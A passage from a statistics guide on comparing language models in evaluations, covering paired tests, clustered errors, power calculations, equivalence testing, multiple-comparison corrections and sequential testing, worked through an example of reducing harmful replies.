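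Arawjo found that the Bayesian method deteriorates beyond about 125 items, which is a better reason to choose the Bonett-Price interval. The deterioration probably occurs because fewer of the 10,000 random combinations the method draws fit the data well as the set grows, so the interval depends on only a few of them. More draws would probably help, but a user would have to know when they were needed. The Bonett-Price interval needs no simulation and approaches the ordinary paired interval as the set grows, so it is the safer default for independent items.

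### Graded scores and repeated answers

McNemar's test only works when each model has one yes-or-no outcome per item. If the scores are marks from 1 to 5, or averages over several answers, researchers usually choose between the paired t-test and the Wilcoxon signed-rank test.

The paired t-test divides the average difference by its paired standard error and compares the result with a t distribution. The Wilcoxon test ranks the differences by size, ignoring their sign, and compares the total rank of the positive differences with that of the negative ones. In Arawjo's simulations of continuous scores, the two tests performed almost identically, with false-positive rates just under 5% and power of about 54%. On marks from 1 to 5, the Wilcoxon test had a slightly lower false-positive rate (4.1% against 4.7%) and slightly less power (47% against 49%).

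Arawjo recommends the Wilcoxon test, partly because it doesn't assume a bell curve. But the Wilcoxon test and the t-test can measure different things. Suppose a new model scores 2 points higher than the old one on 18 of 20 items and 30 points lower on the other two. Its average is 1.2 points lower, yet the Wilcoxon test gives a significant result in its favor, with a p-value of about 0.007, because the test uses only the ranks of the two large losses, not their size. For a safety test in which a few severe failures matter most, calling the new model better would be a serious mistake. The t-test is the better match if the claim is about the average score.

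Results from repeated or reworded prompts also have to be combined before testing. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, compares models before and after fine-tuning on two sets of questions, one about self-interest and one about human oversight. Each set has 30 questions in six wordings, or 180 prompts. Since answers to different wordings of one question are correlated, Kaplan treats the question as the independent unit and resamples whole questions. For each set, a paired t-test would suit the 30 average differences, one per question, but not the 180 separate differences.

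Kaplan also compares two independent samples of answers from the same model, which should show no difference. Any team can easily run this check, and a significant result would suggest a fault in the test procedure or the analysis.

### Models tested on different items

When the models answered different items, their results can't be paired, and Fisher's exact test is the usual choice for small sets of yes-or-no outcomes. Suppose one model gives no harmful replies to 20 prompts and another gives five to a different 20. The test takes the total of five harmful replies in 40 as fixed and calculates how often all five would fall in the same group by chance. The probability that all five come from the second model is (20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16)/(40 × 39 × 38 × 37 × 36), or 2.4%. Doubling this to include the case where all five come from the first model gives a p-value of 0.047.

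The difference between 0% and 25% is barely significant, even though it looks large. If the second model had given four harmful replies instead of five, the p-value would be 0.11. If a grader had marked one of the first model's replies as harmful, making the counts one and five, the p-value would be 0.18.

Like the exact McNemar test, Fisher's test is conservative, and Bowyer and colleagues consider it too conservative for small sets. Their unpaired Bayesian method gives a 1.0% probability that the first model has the higher true rate, while the one-sided p-value from Fisher's test is 2.4%. The two numbers mean different things, but the comparison shows how much the choice of method matters with 20 items. They cite a 1969 result that explains the gap: Fisher's test is equivalent to a Bayesian analysis whose priors assume the most extreme difference between the models, in the direction opposite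 to the one being tested.

### The worked example under each method

The next table collects the results for the 12.5-point drop. The unpaired rows show what the team would have found if it had kept only the totals, or if the models had answered different prompts. The last row assumes that the differences have an intraclass correlation of 0.2 within templates, which gives a design effect of 1.8 and raises the paired standard error from 5.7 to 7.6 points.

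| Method | 95% interval (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired standard error | −0.5 to 25.5 | 0.060 |
| Fisher's exact test | | 0.094 |
| Bayesian, unpaired | −1 to 25 | |
| Paired standard error | 1.3 to 23.7 | 0.028 |
| Bonett-Price | 0.8 to 23.6 | |
| McNemar, exact | | 0.052 |
| McNemar, mid-p | | 0.035 |
| Paired, clustered by template | −2.5 to 27.5 | 0.10 |

A team could truthfully report either "significant" or "not significant" by choosing a row. A result that depends on the method in this way is borderline, whichever side of 0.05 the reported p-value falls on. A small change in the data can also change the verdict. If a grader had marked one more of the changed model's replies as harmful, turning one of the 16 favourable pairs into a tie, the mid-p value would have risen from 0.035 to 0.052.

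The team therefore has to choose its method before seeing the results. Trying all eight and reporting the most favourable one would produce false positives more often than any single method does, and so would switching from the exact test to mid-p after getting 0.052. The design should determine the choice. These models answered the same prompts, which rules out the unpaired methods. If the claim is about new scenarios, the fact that the prompts came from templates also rules out any method that treats the 80 pairs as independent, including both versions of McNemar's test.

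The last row is the appropriate one for that claim, though its interval is slightly too narrow. With the t multiplier for 16 templates, the interval runs from −3.8 to 28.8 points. The correlation of 0.2 is also an assumption. The relevant correlation is between differences, not between one model's scores, and it could be lower than 0.2 if variants of a template that are hard for one model are equally hard for the other. The interval would exclude zero only if the correlation were below about 0.015, which is unlikely for five variants of the same request.

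Once the team has the results, it can estimate the effect of the templates instead of assuming it. Miller's clustered formula also works on paired differences. If the templates are of equal size, a paired t-test on the 16 template averages is equivalent. Suppose the change reduced harmful replies by three in two templates, by two in four templates and by one in two templates. It made no difference in three templates, and increased harmful replies by one in four templates and by two in one template. These figures add up to the 16 favourable and 6 unfavourable pairs. The t-test gives a standard error of 7.9 points, an interval from −4.4 to 29.4 and a p-value of about 0.14.

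The evidence is stronger for the narrower claim about further variants of the same 16 templates. With a correlation of 0.2, the interval for that claim is about 2.5 to 22.5 points. The team could reasonably report that the change reduced harmful replies on these scenarios, but that the test was too small to show whether it would do so on others.

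## How many items a difference needs

In the worked example, 80 prompts were too few to show whether the change would reduce harmful replies in new scenarios. The team could have found this out with a power calculation before writing any prompts. The inputs are an acceptable false-positive rate, the desired power, the variance of the difference between the models, and the smallest difference that would matter to the team.

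### The sample-size formula

Let δ be the true difference between two models and SE the standard error of its estimate. At the usual threshold, an estimate is significant if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. Estimates from repeated tests form a bell curve centred on δ, and 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. The test therefore has 80% power when that point coincides with the significance threshold:

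δ = 1.96 × SE + 0.84 × SE = 2.8 × SE

For a paired comparison, SE is √(V/n), where V is the variance of the item-by-item differences. Substituting this and solving for n gives the number of items:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / δ²

Solving for δ instead gives the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true difference that n items will detect 80% of the time:

δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(V/n)

Because n is inversely proportional to the square of δ, detecting half the difference takes four times as many items. Raising the power from 80% to 90% replaces 0.84 with 1.28 in the formula and takes about a third more items.

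In the worked example, V is 0.259, so 80 unrelated prompts have a minimum detectable effect of 16 points. A smaller true difference could still produce a significant result, but less often. If the true reduction were 12.5 points, 80 prompts would detect it 59% of the time, and reaching 80% power would take about 130 prompts.

These figures don't account for prompts that share a template. With the design effect of 1.8 assumed earlier, the minimum detectable effect rises to 21 points, and the power to detect a 12.5-point reduction falls to 37%. The team would need about 235 prompts, or 47 templates with five variants each. With two variants per template, about 156 prompts would be enough, but they would have to come from 78 templates.

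*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* checked the formula on three pairs of real models whose scores differed by 6 to 10 points. It repeatedly sampled the number of items the formula prescribes and ran McNemar's test on each sample. The test detected the difference in 80% to 83% of samples, but in only about 70% when the samples had a fifth fewer items.

### Choosing the inputs

A team planning a test doesn't yet know V. For yes-or-no scores, V equals the share of items on which the models' outcomes differ, minus δ². In the worked example, the models differed on 27.5% of prompts. Detecting a 12.5-point reduction would take about 70 prompts if they had differed on 15%, and about 190 if they had differed on 40%. A team can best estimate this share from the results of an earlier pair of similar models.

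Without such results, a team can use Wang's rule of thumb that V is close to p(1 − p), where p is one model's rate. For a baseline rate of 30%, this gives V = 0.21 and a requirement of about 105 prompts, a fifth fewer than this case needs. Planning for more prompts than the rule gives is sensible, especially when fine-tuning may change the model's behaviour on many prompts in both directions.

The value of δ should be the smallest difference that would change a decision. If the team would adopt the new training method for a 5-point reduction, it should plan for 5 points, even if it hopes for 15. With the worked example's variance, detecting a 5-point reduction takes about 815 unrelated prompts. A team that has only 80 would probably miss a reduction of that size, so it can look for a more sensitive measure or drop the comparison.

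Readers can also estimate a published test's minimum detectable effect by multiplying half the width of the difference's confidence interval by about 1.4. The interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the difference, and the minimum detectable effect is 2.8 standard errors.

### What common test sizes can detect

The table gives minimum detectable effects in percentage points, at 80% power and the usual significance threshold. The paired columns use V = p(1 − p). In the unpaired column, each model answers its own set of n items, which doubles the variance. All items are unrelated.

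| Items per model | Rate near 50%, paired | Rate near 50%, unpaired | Rate near 10%, paired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 31 | 44 | 19 (too few items for a fall) |
| 50 | 20 | 28 | 12 (too few items for a fall) |
| 100 | 14 | 20 | 8 |
| 200 | 10 | 14 | 6 |
| 500 | 6 | 9 | 4 |

Most small projects fall in the first three rows, where only large differences are reliably detectable. A set of 50 items can usually distinguish a model that fails half the time from one that fails 30% of the time, but detecting a 5-point difference near a 50% failure rate takes nearly 800.

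The unpaired design is even less sensitive. UVA StatLab's *2 Proportion tests* gives an example that compares 30% with 25%, using 300 people in each group, and the power is only 28%. If two models had these rates on the same 300 prompts and their scores had a correlation of 0.5, the power would be about 49%.

The same limits apply to public leaderboards on a larger scale. *Resolution Diagnostics* compared every pair of five open models on four benchmarks with more than 1,000 items each, making 40 comparisons. It then checked whether each benchmark had enough items to detect a difference of the observed size with 80% power. The benchmarks had enough items for all 23 differences above 5 points, but for none of the seven differences of 2 points or less.

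### Where the approximation fails

The formula assumes that the estimated difference follows a bell curve, which is a poor approximation when the models' outcomes differ on only a few items. In the first row of the table, for example, they would differ on about seven of the 20 items, and the exact McNemar test would detect the 31-point difference less than 60% of the time.

For rare behaviours, the formula can give impossible answers. The table's entry for 50 items is a drop of 12 points, but a rate of 10% can fall by only 10, so even eliminating the behaviour would not be reliably detectable. A baseline model with that rate gives an average of five harmful replies in 50 prompts, and the exact test needs at least six discordant pairs. If the changed model never gives a harmful reply, the exact test needs 78 prompts for 80% power, while the formula gives 71.

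In such cases, calculating power from the number of discordant pairs is safer. Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026), in *Qistas*, did this for a planned test of how fairly language models treat different groups in Iraq. Part of the test will give a model paired requests that differ only in the group mentioned, and record whether the model refuses one but answers the other. The table shows how lopsided the refusals must be for the exact McNemar test to have 80% power.

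| Discordant pairs | Smallest detectable split |
|---|---|
| 6 | 96:4 |
| 9 | 91:9 |
| 12 | 87:13 |
| 15 | 84:16 |
| 20 | 80:20 |
| 25 | 77:23 |

Alseelawi and Aljumaily first planned 30 pairs of requests. They assumed that the model would treat the two requests differently in 30% of pairs, which would give nine discordant pairs. With so few, they could detect a difference only if nearly all of them went the same way, so they raised the number of pairs to 50. They calculate that detecting a 3:1 split would still take about 30 discordant pairs, or 60% of the larger set. They made this calculation before running any model, when they could still enlarge the test.

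Having few clusters, such as templates or tasks, causes a similar problem because the t distribution then requires larger multipliers than 1.96 and 0.84. For the 16 templates in the worked example, the multipliers sum to about 3.0 instead of 2.8, which raises the minimum detectable effect from 21 to 23 points.

A power calculation can overstate the sample size if it treats repeated runs of the same task as independent. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (Lamberti, 2026) compared two ways of giving models feedback on code. Each model attempted 36 tasks 13 times with each kind of feedback, producing 468 pairs of runs per model. The original power calculation treated all 468 as independent. But repeated runs of a task were so alike that, for one model's output length, the 468 pairs provided about as much information as 45 independent ones.

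Lamberti reanalysed the data with the task as the unit, and reports that the number of tasks was never based on a power calculation. The tasks fell into six groups of six by file size. Six tasks can detect only effects of about 1.4 standard deviations of the differences between tasks or more, although the normal formula would give 1.1. Lamberti therefore presents the results for each file size as descriptive and bases the conclusions on larger groups.

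### How repeated answers change the requirement

Miller's version of the formula shows how much repeated answers help. It splits the paired variance into data noise and each model's prediction noise:

V = data variance of the difference + prediction variance of A / K + prediction variance of B / K

Here K is the number of answers each model gives to every item. Miller applies the formula to two examples with invented values. In the first, scores have no prediction noise, as with next-token probabilities, and detecting a 3-point difference takes 969 questions. Miller therefore recommends that new evaluations contain at least 1,000 questions. In the second, a test has 198 questions and each model has a prediction variance of 1/6. Raising K from 1 to 10 reduces the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

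Both examples use 1/9 for the data variance of the difference, as the November 2024 version of the paper does. As described earlier, this appears to be a slip for 1/12.

| Example | Printed result | Result with 1/12 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to detect 3 points, no prediction noise | 969 | 727 |
| Minimum detectable effect, 198 questions, K = 1 | 13.2 points | 12.9 points |
| Minimum detectable effect, 198 questions, K = 10 | 7.5 points | 6.8 points |

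The slip makes the requirements too strict, so a team that followed the printed figures would have more power than it planned for. A bigger problem for most teams is that the recommendation of 1,000 questions assumes no prediction noise. A thousand questions is too few to detect a 3-point difference in most tests where each model answers each question once. If those answers are yes-or-no, the same assumptions give V = 1/12 + 1/6 + 1/6, or 5/12, and detecting 3 points takes about 3,630 questions. Wang's rule of thumb gives about 2,180 for models near 50%.

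In the 198-question example, collecting ten answers per question nearly halves the minimum detectable effect, but even unlimited answers would reduce it only to 5.7 points.

### A trap in power calculators

Many power calculators ask for two rates and return a sample size per group, because they are meant for comparing two separate groups of people. A user comparing two models on the same items may try to correct the result by multiplying it by one minus the correlation between the models' scores. Whether this works depends on what the calculator returned.

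*Resolution Diagnostics* gives the example of two models with rates of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.3. Their paired variance is 0.327, so detecting the 5-point difference takes 1,028 items. According to the paper, three common tools return 736, or 515 after multiplying by 0.7, which is about half the correct number. A fourth tool returns 1,471, or 1,030 after the same multiplication.

The factor of two comes from counting only one model's variance. Both models contribute to the variance of the paired difference, which is about 2p(1 − p) × (1 − correlation) when both rates are near p. Using p(1 − p) × (1 − correlation) instead halves the calculated number of items. With 515 items, the comparison here would have only about 51% power.

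The arithmetic is correct, but the paper appears to be wrong about one of the tools. It lists the two-sample function of pwr, a package for the statistical language R, among those that return 736. Ford's *Getting started with the pwr package* shows that function returning 1,565 per group for rates of 55% and 50%. For 65% and 60%, it would return about 1,471, and multiplying that by 0.7 would give nearly the right answer. The package's one-sample function, which compares a single group with a fixed rate, does follow the convention that gives 736. A user who chose it by mistake and multiplied the result by 0.7 would get too few items.

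The paper also calls Miller's formula unpaired, although Miller says it assumes a paired analysis. The paper finds that paired tests typically need fewer than half as many items as "Miller's unpaired formula" requires (the median ratio was 2.15). This ratio is a fair measure of what pairing saves, but it isn't evidence of a fault in Miller's formula. Entering the paired variance directly into the formula avoids the calculator problem.

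### Why significant results from small tests exaggerate

A test with low power often misses real differences, and the significant estimates it does produce tend to be too large and are sometimes in the wrong direction. Suppose a change in training reduces harmful replies by 5 points, and a team's test has a standard error of 7 points, slightly less than the clustered standard error in the worked example. The test's power is about 11%. An estimate is significant only if it is more than 13.7 points from zero, so every significant estimate is at least 2.7 times the true effect in size. Those in the right direction average about 17 points. About 3% of the significant estimates are in the wrong direction, so the change appears to have made the model more harmful.

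If many teams ran this test and published only significant results, most published reductions would be about 17 points, even if every team ran its test honestly and analysed it correctly. Another team that repeated the experiment at the same size would usually find nothing significant.

The exaggeration can also make follow-up studies too small. A team that took the published 17 points as its δ would conclude that it needed about 30% more items than the original test. To detect the true 5-point effect with 80% power, it would need about 15 times as many items as the original test.

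Card and colleagues warned in 2020 that underpowered experiments were common in natural language processing and made exaggerated findings more likely. Claimed improvements on WNLI averaged 1.7 points, about a third of the smallest improvement they estimated the test could reliably detect. Under the normal approximation, a true 1.7-point improvement would reach significance about 15% of the time, and only when the measured improvement exceeded 3.7 points.

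Models that answer questions about long videos usually see only a few frames. In *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?*, Lin (2026) tested whether choosing those frames carefully works better than spacing them evenly. The full test had 900 questions, and Lin had used the first 200 while developing the method.

| Comparison | First 200 questions (points) | All 900 questions (points) |
|---|---|---|
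| Chosen frames vs evenly spaced | +3.5 | +1.2 |
| Chosen frames and speech transcript vs evenly spaced | +6.5 | +1.7 |
| Planner that decides when to add text vs always adding the transcript | −3.0 | +0.6 |

Lin had developed the method on the first 200 questions, which could explain part of the decline. To separate this effect from chance, Lin drew 20,000 random sets of 200 questions from the full 900 and recomputed the first comparison on each. The difference had the opposite sign to the full result in 35.8% of the sets. Of the estimates, 95% fell within a range of 10.5 points, and the original 3.5-point difference was not unusual among them.

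The full result of 1.2 points is not distinguishable from zero, so the sign changes show only that estimates from 200 questions are unstable, not that they often give the wrong answer. Lin calculates minimum detectable effects of 8.3 to 10.4 points for comparisons of this size, while researchers typically claim gains of 1 to 5 points. Detecting a true gain of 1.2 points would take around 10,000 questions.

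### Claims of no difference

Alignment projects often need to show that a change did no damage. Suppose the team in the worked example wants to claim that fine-tuning left the model's general knowledge unharmed. It asks both models the same 100 questions, all unrelated to the fine-tuning. The baseline gets 70 right and the fine-tuned model 67. On 17 questions only one model is right, the baseline on 10 and the fine-tuned model on 7. The exact McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.63, and the team reports "no significant loss of capability".

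The statement is true, but it is weak evidence that the model did not get worse. The 95% interval for the difference runs from a gain of 5 points to a loss of 11. A loss of 11 points would matter to most users, and this test would miss a true loss of 10 about a third of the time. Non-significant results are easier to get with smaller tests, so treating one as evidence of equality would reward teams for collecting less data.

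To support the claim, the team has to decide before the test how large a loss it would tolerate, which is called the margin. If the margin is 5 points, the null hypothesis is "the loss is at least 5 points", and the team needs data that reject it. Statisticians call this a non-inferiority test. The team computes a one-sided 95% upper limit for the loss, which is the estimate plus 1.645 standard errors, and checks whether it is below the margin. Here the limit is 3 + 1.645 × 4.1, or 9.7 points, which is above the 5-point margin, so the data don't support the claim.

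The sample-size formula for this test uses 1.645 instead of 1.96, because only one direction matters, and replaces δ with the distance between the true loss and the margin. If fine-tuning causes no true loss and the models still differ on 17% of questions, the team needs about 420 questions for an 80% chance of supporting the claim. If the true loss is 1 point, the team needs about 660. With a margin of 2 points and no true loss, it would need about 2,600. Showing that a model is unharmed often takes more questions than showing that a safety method works, because the margin is usually smaller than the improvement the method aims for.

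An equivalence test rules out meaningful differences in both directions. The usual procedure runs two one-sided tests, which is the same as checking whether the whole 90% interval lies within the margin on either side of zero. The interval is 90% because each end allows a 5% chance of error. With a margin of 5 points, the knowledge test would need about 580 questions.

Lin used an equivalence test on the video results. On the full 900 questions, the 90% interval for the change in accuracy from choosing frames ran from −1.2 to 3.7 points, which is within a margin of 5 points but not 3. Lin can therefore say that choosing frames did not change accuracy by 5 points or more in this setting, but a gain of 2 or 3 points remains possible. Lin set the margin at the top of the range of gains that other researchers had claimed. A team that chose its margin after seeing the interval could always pick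 one wide enough to contain it.

Alseelawi and Aljumaily will report the smallest effect the test could have detected alongside every finding of "no evidence of an effect", so that readers don't mistake a weak test for a reassuring result. Once the data are in, the confidence interval is more informative because it shows which differences are still plausible given the result. In the knowledge test, the minimum detectable effect is about 11.5 points whatever the models score, but the interval would shift if the changed model had scored 72 instead of 67.

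### Power computed from the observed difference

Some researchers calculate power after the test by using the observed difference as δ. For a given test, this "observed power" depends only on the p-value, so it adds no information. A result with a p-value of 0.05 lies 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true difference equaled the observed one, half of repeated estimates would fall above that threshold and half below, so the observed power is 50%. A p-value of 0.10 gives about 38%, and a p-value of 0.01 gives about 73%.

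Every non-significant result therefore has an observed power below about 50%. A team that says "the difference was not significant, but our power was only 38%" has reported the same fact twice. It can't conclude that a larger test would have found the effect, because a non-significant result for a change that does nothing would also have low observed power. *Resolution Diagnostics* attributes this criticism to a 2001 paper by Hoenig and Heisey.

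The 59% and 37% calculated earlier for a 12.5-point reduction have the same weakness if the 12.5 comes from the team's own results. They help with planning only if the team has a separate reason to care about a reduction of that size.

*Resolution Diagnostics* proposes a related measure for leaderboards, the number of items in the benchmark divided by the number needed to detect the observed difference with 80% power. In one of its examples, two models differ by 0.46 points on 10,042 items. The p-value is 0.049, but 80% power would require 20,255 items, so the ratio is about a half. A p-value just under 0.05 corresponds to a ratio of about a half because significance at the 5% level requires a difference of 1.96 standard errors, 80% power requires 2.8, and (1.96/2.8)² is 0.49.

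The paper acknowledges that for a single comparison, the ratio contains no information beyond the p-value, but argues that readers may find it easier to interpret. A ratio of one half can show them that a barely significant difference could easily fail to reappear on a new test of the same size. But readers could also mistake the ratio for independent evidence against the result, or treat 20,255 items as a reliable target for a follow-up, even though the observed difference may be exaggerated. A confidence interval shows the uncertainty more directly, and the size of a follow-up test should be based on the smallest difference that matters.

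## Testing many things and stopping early

The error rates given so far apply to a team that plans one comparison and tests it once, but few projects work like that. A team studying steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a fixed vector to its internal activations, might try five layers, four steering strengths and three ways of scoring the replies, for a total of 60 comparisons. Even if steering does nothing, about three of the 60 will be significant at the 5% level. Each test is valid on its own, but not if the team chooses which one to report after seeing the results.

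### How much the best result exaggerates

When there is no real difference, twenty independent tests have a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of producing at least one p-value below 0.05. The probability of at least one false positive in a set of tests is called the family-wise error rate.

The winning setting's estimated improvement is also too large. Suppose a team tests ten steering strengths, each on its own 80 prompts, and none of them changes the true harmful-reply rate of 30%. Each measured rate has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. The lowest of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, so the lowest measured rate will be about 22%, a spurious improvement of nearly 8 points.

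| Conditions tried | Chance of at least one false positive | Average lead of the best over the mean (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 2.8 |
| 5 | 23% | 5.8 |
| 10 | 40% | 7.7 |
| 20 | 64% | 9.3 |
| 50 | 92% | 11.2 |

Conditions that answer the same prompts share some of the random variation in their scores, which makes the problem smaller. With a correlation of 0.5, the best of ten leads by about 5.4 points instead of 7.7. The false-positive rate falls too. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models on 400 shared questions and tested all six pairs. At least one pair differed significantly in 19% of the simulations, compared with 26% for six independent tests.

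### One primary comparison, or a fresh set

The easiest remedy is to name one primary comparison before the run and specify its condition, metric, items and test. That comparison's false-positive rate stays at 5% however many other things the team tries, provided the team reports those as secondary.

Often the team can't name the comparison in advance because it doesn't yet know which layer or strength works. It can then choose the best setting on one set of items and test it on another. Because the second set wasn't used to choose the setting, the score on it is free of selection bias, and a single test at the 5% level is enough. The second set should use new templates, since variants of the old items would carry over some of the luck that made the setting look good.

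Splitting an already small set makes differences harder to detect. If the team in the worked example kept 40 of its 80 prompts for confirmation, the minimum detectable effect would rise from 16 points to about 22.5, even with unrelated prompts. It is usually better to write new prompts and test only the winner on them. The team also has to use these prompts only once, because trying the runner-up on them after the winner fails would be selecting again.

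A fresh set gives an unbiased estimate of the effect, whereas the corrections described next adjust the p-value and leave the exaggerated estimate unchanged. It also covers choices that nobody can count, such as dropping a template that looked odd or rewording the grader's instructions after reading some replies.

### Correcting the p-values

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With four tests and an overall threshold of 5%, a result is significant only if its p-value is at most 0.0125. The probability of at least one false positive can't exceed the sum of the separate probabilities, so it stays at or below 5% however the tests are related. By the power formula, keeping the same power requires about 70% more items when correcting for 10 comparisons and about 110% more when correcting for 40.

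Holm's procedure gives the same guarantee with a less strict rule. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and relaxes the threshold after each success. With s tests, the j-th smallest p-value has to be at most α/(s − j + 1), as *Control of generalized error rates in multiple testing* (2007) sets out, where α is the overall error rate, here 0.05. The procedure stops at the first failure. Suppose a team compares four steering strengths with the baseline:

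| p-value | Holm threshold | Holm | Bonferroni (0.0125) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 0.05/4 = 0.0125 | significant | significant |
| 0.015 | 0.05/3 = 0.0167 | significant | not significant |
| 0.030 | 0.05/2 = 0.025 | not significant, stop | not significant |
| 0.045 | not reached | not significant | not significant |

Without correction, all four would count as significant. Software often prints adjusted p-values instead, which the user compares with 0.05. Holm's adjusted values are the original p-values, from smallest to largest, multiplied by 4, 3, 2 and 1, except that an adjusted value can't be lower than the one before it. Here they are 0.016, 0.045, 0.060 and 0.060.

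Even with its relaxed thresholds, Holm's procedure keeps the chance of any false positive at or below α. Suppose m of the null hypotheses are true. When the procedure reaches the first of these, at least m tests remain, so the threshold is at most α/m. The chance that any of the m p-values falls that low is at most α. Holm's procedure rejects every null hypothesis that Bonferroni's does, and sometimes more, with the same limit on false positives.

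Both methods allow for the worst case, in which false positives never coincide. Results from the same items usually rise and fall together, and the Romano-Wolf procedure takes advantage of this:

1. Divide each observed difference by its standard error.
2. Resample the items with replacement, keeping all the conditions' scores on an item together. Subtract the observed differences, so that the resamples show what chance alone would produce.
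3. In each resample, record the largest standardised difference among all the comparisons. The 95th percentile of these maxima is the threshold.
4. Declare significant every comparison that exceeds the threshold, remove those, and repeat with the rest until none passes.

For ten unrelated comparisons, the threshold would be about 2.8 standard errors, close to Bonferroni's. If the ten were near-duplicates, such as three similar metrics at neighbouring strengths, the threshold would stay close to 1.96. According to *Valid Simultaneous Inference in High-Dimensional Settings (with the hdm package for R)* (2018), the procedure's advantage over Bonferroni and Holm is that it uses the dependence between tests.

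Arawjo recommends Romano-Wolf for sets of at least 30 items. The procedure uses the items themselves to estimate how the largest difference varies, and a few lopsided yes-or-no results contain too little information for that. On samples of 10 items from real benchmarks, its family-wise error rate was 7.8%. The rate was below 5% from 15 items upwards, but Arawjo considers the method unstable below about 20, so the limit of 30 leaves a margin. Arawjo also advises against the method at any sample size if the rarer outcome occurs fewer than five times in any condition, which will often be the case when that outcome is a harmful reply.

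In those cases Arawjo recommends Shaffer's procedure, a refinement of Holm's for comparing every condition with every other. It uses the fact that some combinations of results are impossible. With three models, for example, if A and B differ, C can't equal both, so at most one of the two remaining null hypotheses can be true. If a team only compares each condition with a baseline, Shaffer's procedure is the same as Holm's.

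The choice matters less than the advice suggests. Arawjo measured how often each method found the truly best condition significantly different from all the others:

| Method | Simulated yes-or-no data | Real benchmark data |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 21.0% | 12.0% |
| Holm | 21.9% | 13.4% |
| Shaffer | 22.8% | 15.1% |
| Romano-Wolf | 22.8% | 14.3% |

These averages include some sets smaller than 30, so they may understate Romano-Wolf's advantage. Even so, a small project loses little by using Holm, which needs only the p-values and simple arithmetic.

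### Corrected leaderboards

Leaderboards compare many models at once, and recent reanalyses have checked how many of their rankings are statistically supported. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* examined the top ten models on a leaderboard for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test with 12,032 questions. Four of the nine gaps between neighbouring ranks were "unresolved", meaning they did not meet the paper's 80%-power standard, which is stricter than statistical significance. One of these four, the 0.86-point gap between ranks 8 and 9, has an exact p-value of 0.008 and would remain significant after Holm's correction for nine tests. The other three are not significant even without correction.

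Treating the 14 subjects as clusters raises the count to six of nine. For ranks 4 and 5, whose 6.6-point gap comes mostly from particular subjects, the correlation within subjects was 0.036. With about 860 questions per subject, that correlation produces a design effect of 31.5 and raises the number of questions needed to detect the gap from 433 to 13,621. The count of six applies to claims about knowledge in general, including subjects outside the test, while the count of four applies to claims about these 14 subjects.

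Mandujano Reyes extends Miller's paired analysis to any number of models. Each score is treated as the sum of an overall average, an effect of the model, an effect of the question and random noise. With two models, this gives the same result as the paired t-test. When there are more, the analyst first tests whether any of the models differ, then compares pairs with a correction for multiple comparisons. Mandujano Reyes applied this to six small open models on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions, where the best scored 29.1% and the worst 23.8%. Five of the 15 pairs differed significantly without correction, and three did after a Bonferroni or Holm correction. Under a slightly different but equally defensible statistical model, one of those three had a p-value of 0.0034, just above the Bonferroni cutoff of 0.0033.

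In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) reanalysed the MMLU scores of nine models from the 2024 technical report on Llama 3. After Holm's correction for all 36 pairs, three of the eight gaps between models adjacent in the ranking were not significant, each with an adjusted p-value of 0.065. Without the correction, all three would have been significant, with p-values of roughly 0.02 to 0.03.

This count is probably too high. Only total scores were public, so Chandrahas had to use an unpaired test and calls the count of three an upper bound. If the models' answers had a correlation of 0.5, as Wang's rule of thumb implies, all three gaps would be significant under the normal approximation after the same correction. The example is better evidence for publishing item-level results than for the claim that a third of such rankings are noise.

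All three reanalyses used well over a thousand questions, and MMLU has 14,042. Standard errors on 80 prompts are about 12 times as large as on the full MMLU-Pro, so if a quick project ranks ten conditions on 80 prompts, most neighbouring ranks will probably be indistinguishable.

### Looking at results as they arrive

A team can also test too often by checking one comparison repeatedly. Suppose it plans 100 prompts, computes a p-value after every 20, and stops as soon as one is below 0.05. If there is no real difference, the five checks produce a false positive about 14% of the time. This is lower than the 23% for five independent tests because each check reuses the earlier data. A team makes the same mistake if it writes 20 more prompts because its first p-value was 0.06.

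The more often researchers look at the results as data come in, the higher the chance of a false positive. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) simulated studies with 100 looks, and 37.6% of them gave false positives. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) simulated a leaderboard of six equally accurate models with 200 looks. Ordinary 95% intervals for the models' ranks led to at least one false statement in 30% to 51% of runs.

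The simplest remedy is to fix the number of items beforehand and test once. Stopping early saves almost no time on a set of 80 prompts that takes an hour to run.

When each item is expensive, a team can use an anytime-valid test, which keeps the false-positive rate within its limit however often the team checks the results. One version works like a series of bets. The team starts with one unit of money and, on every prompt where the two models' outcomes differ, bets a quarter of its current money at even odds that the changed model did better. If the models are equally good, the bets are fair, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20. Reaching 20 units is therefore significant at the 5% level, whenever it happens.

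In the worked example, the changed model won 16 of these bets and lost 6. The money ends at 1.25¹⁶ × 0.75⁶, or about 6.3 units, far short of 20, although McNemar's mid-p value for the same 22 prompts is 0.035. The betting test loses power because it allows stopping at any time. On MMLU-Pro, *Resolution Diagnostics* found that an anytime-valid test raised the required number of questions by a factor of 2.15. In its simulations, the test stopped on average after 1.84 to 2.32 times as many items as a fixed-size test with 80% power needs. That comparison overstates the extra items required, since the anytime-valid test detected the difference at least 97% of the time, and a fixed-size test with 97% power would need about 1.9 times as many items as one with 80% power.

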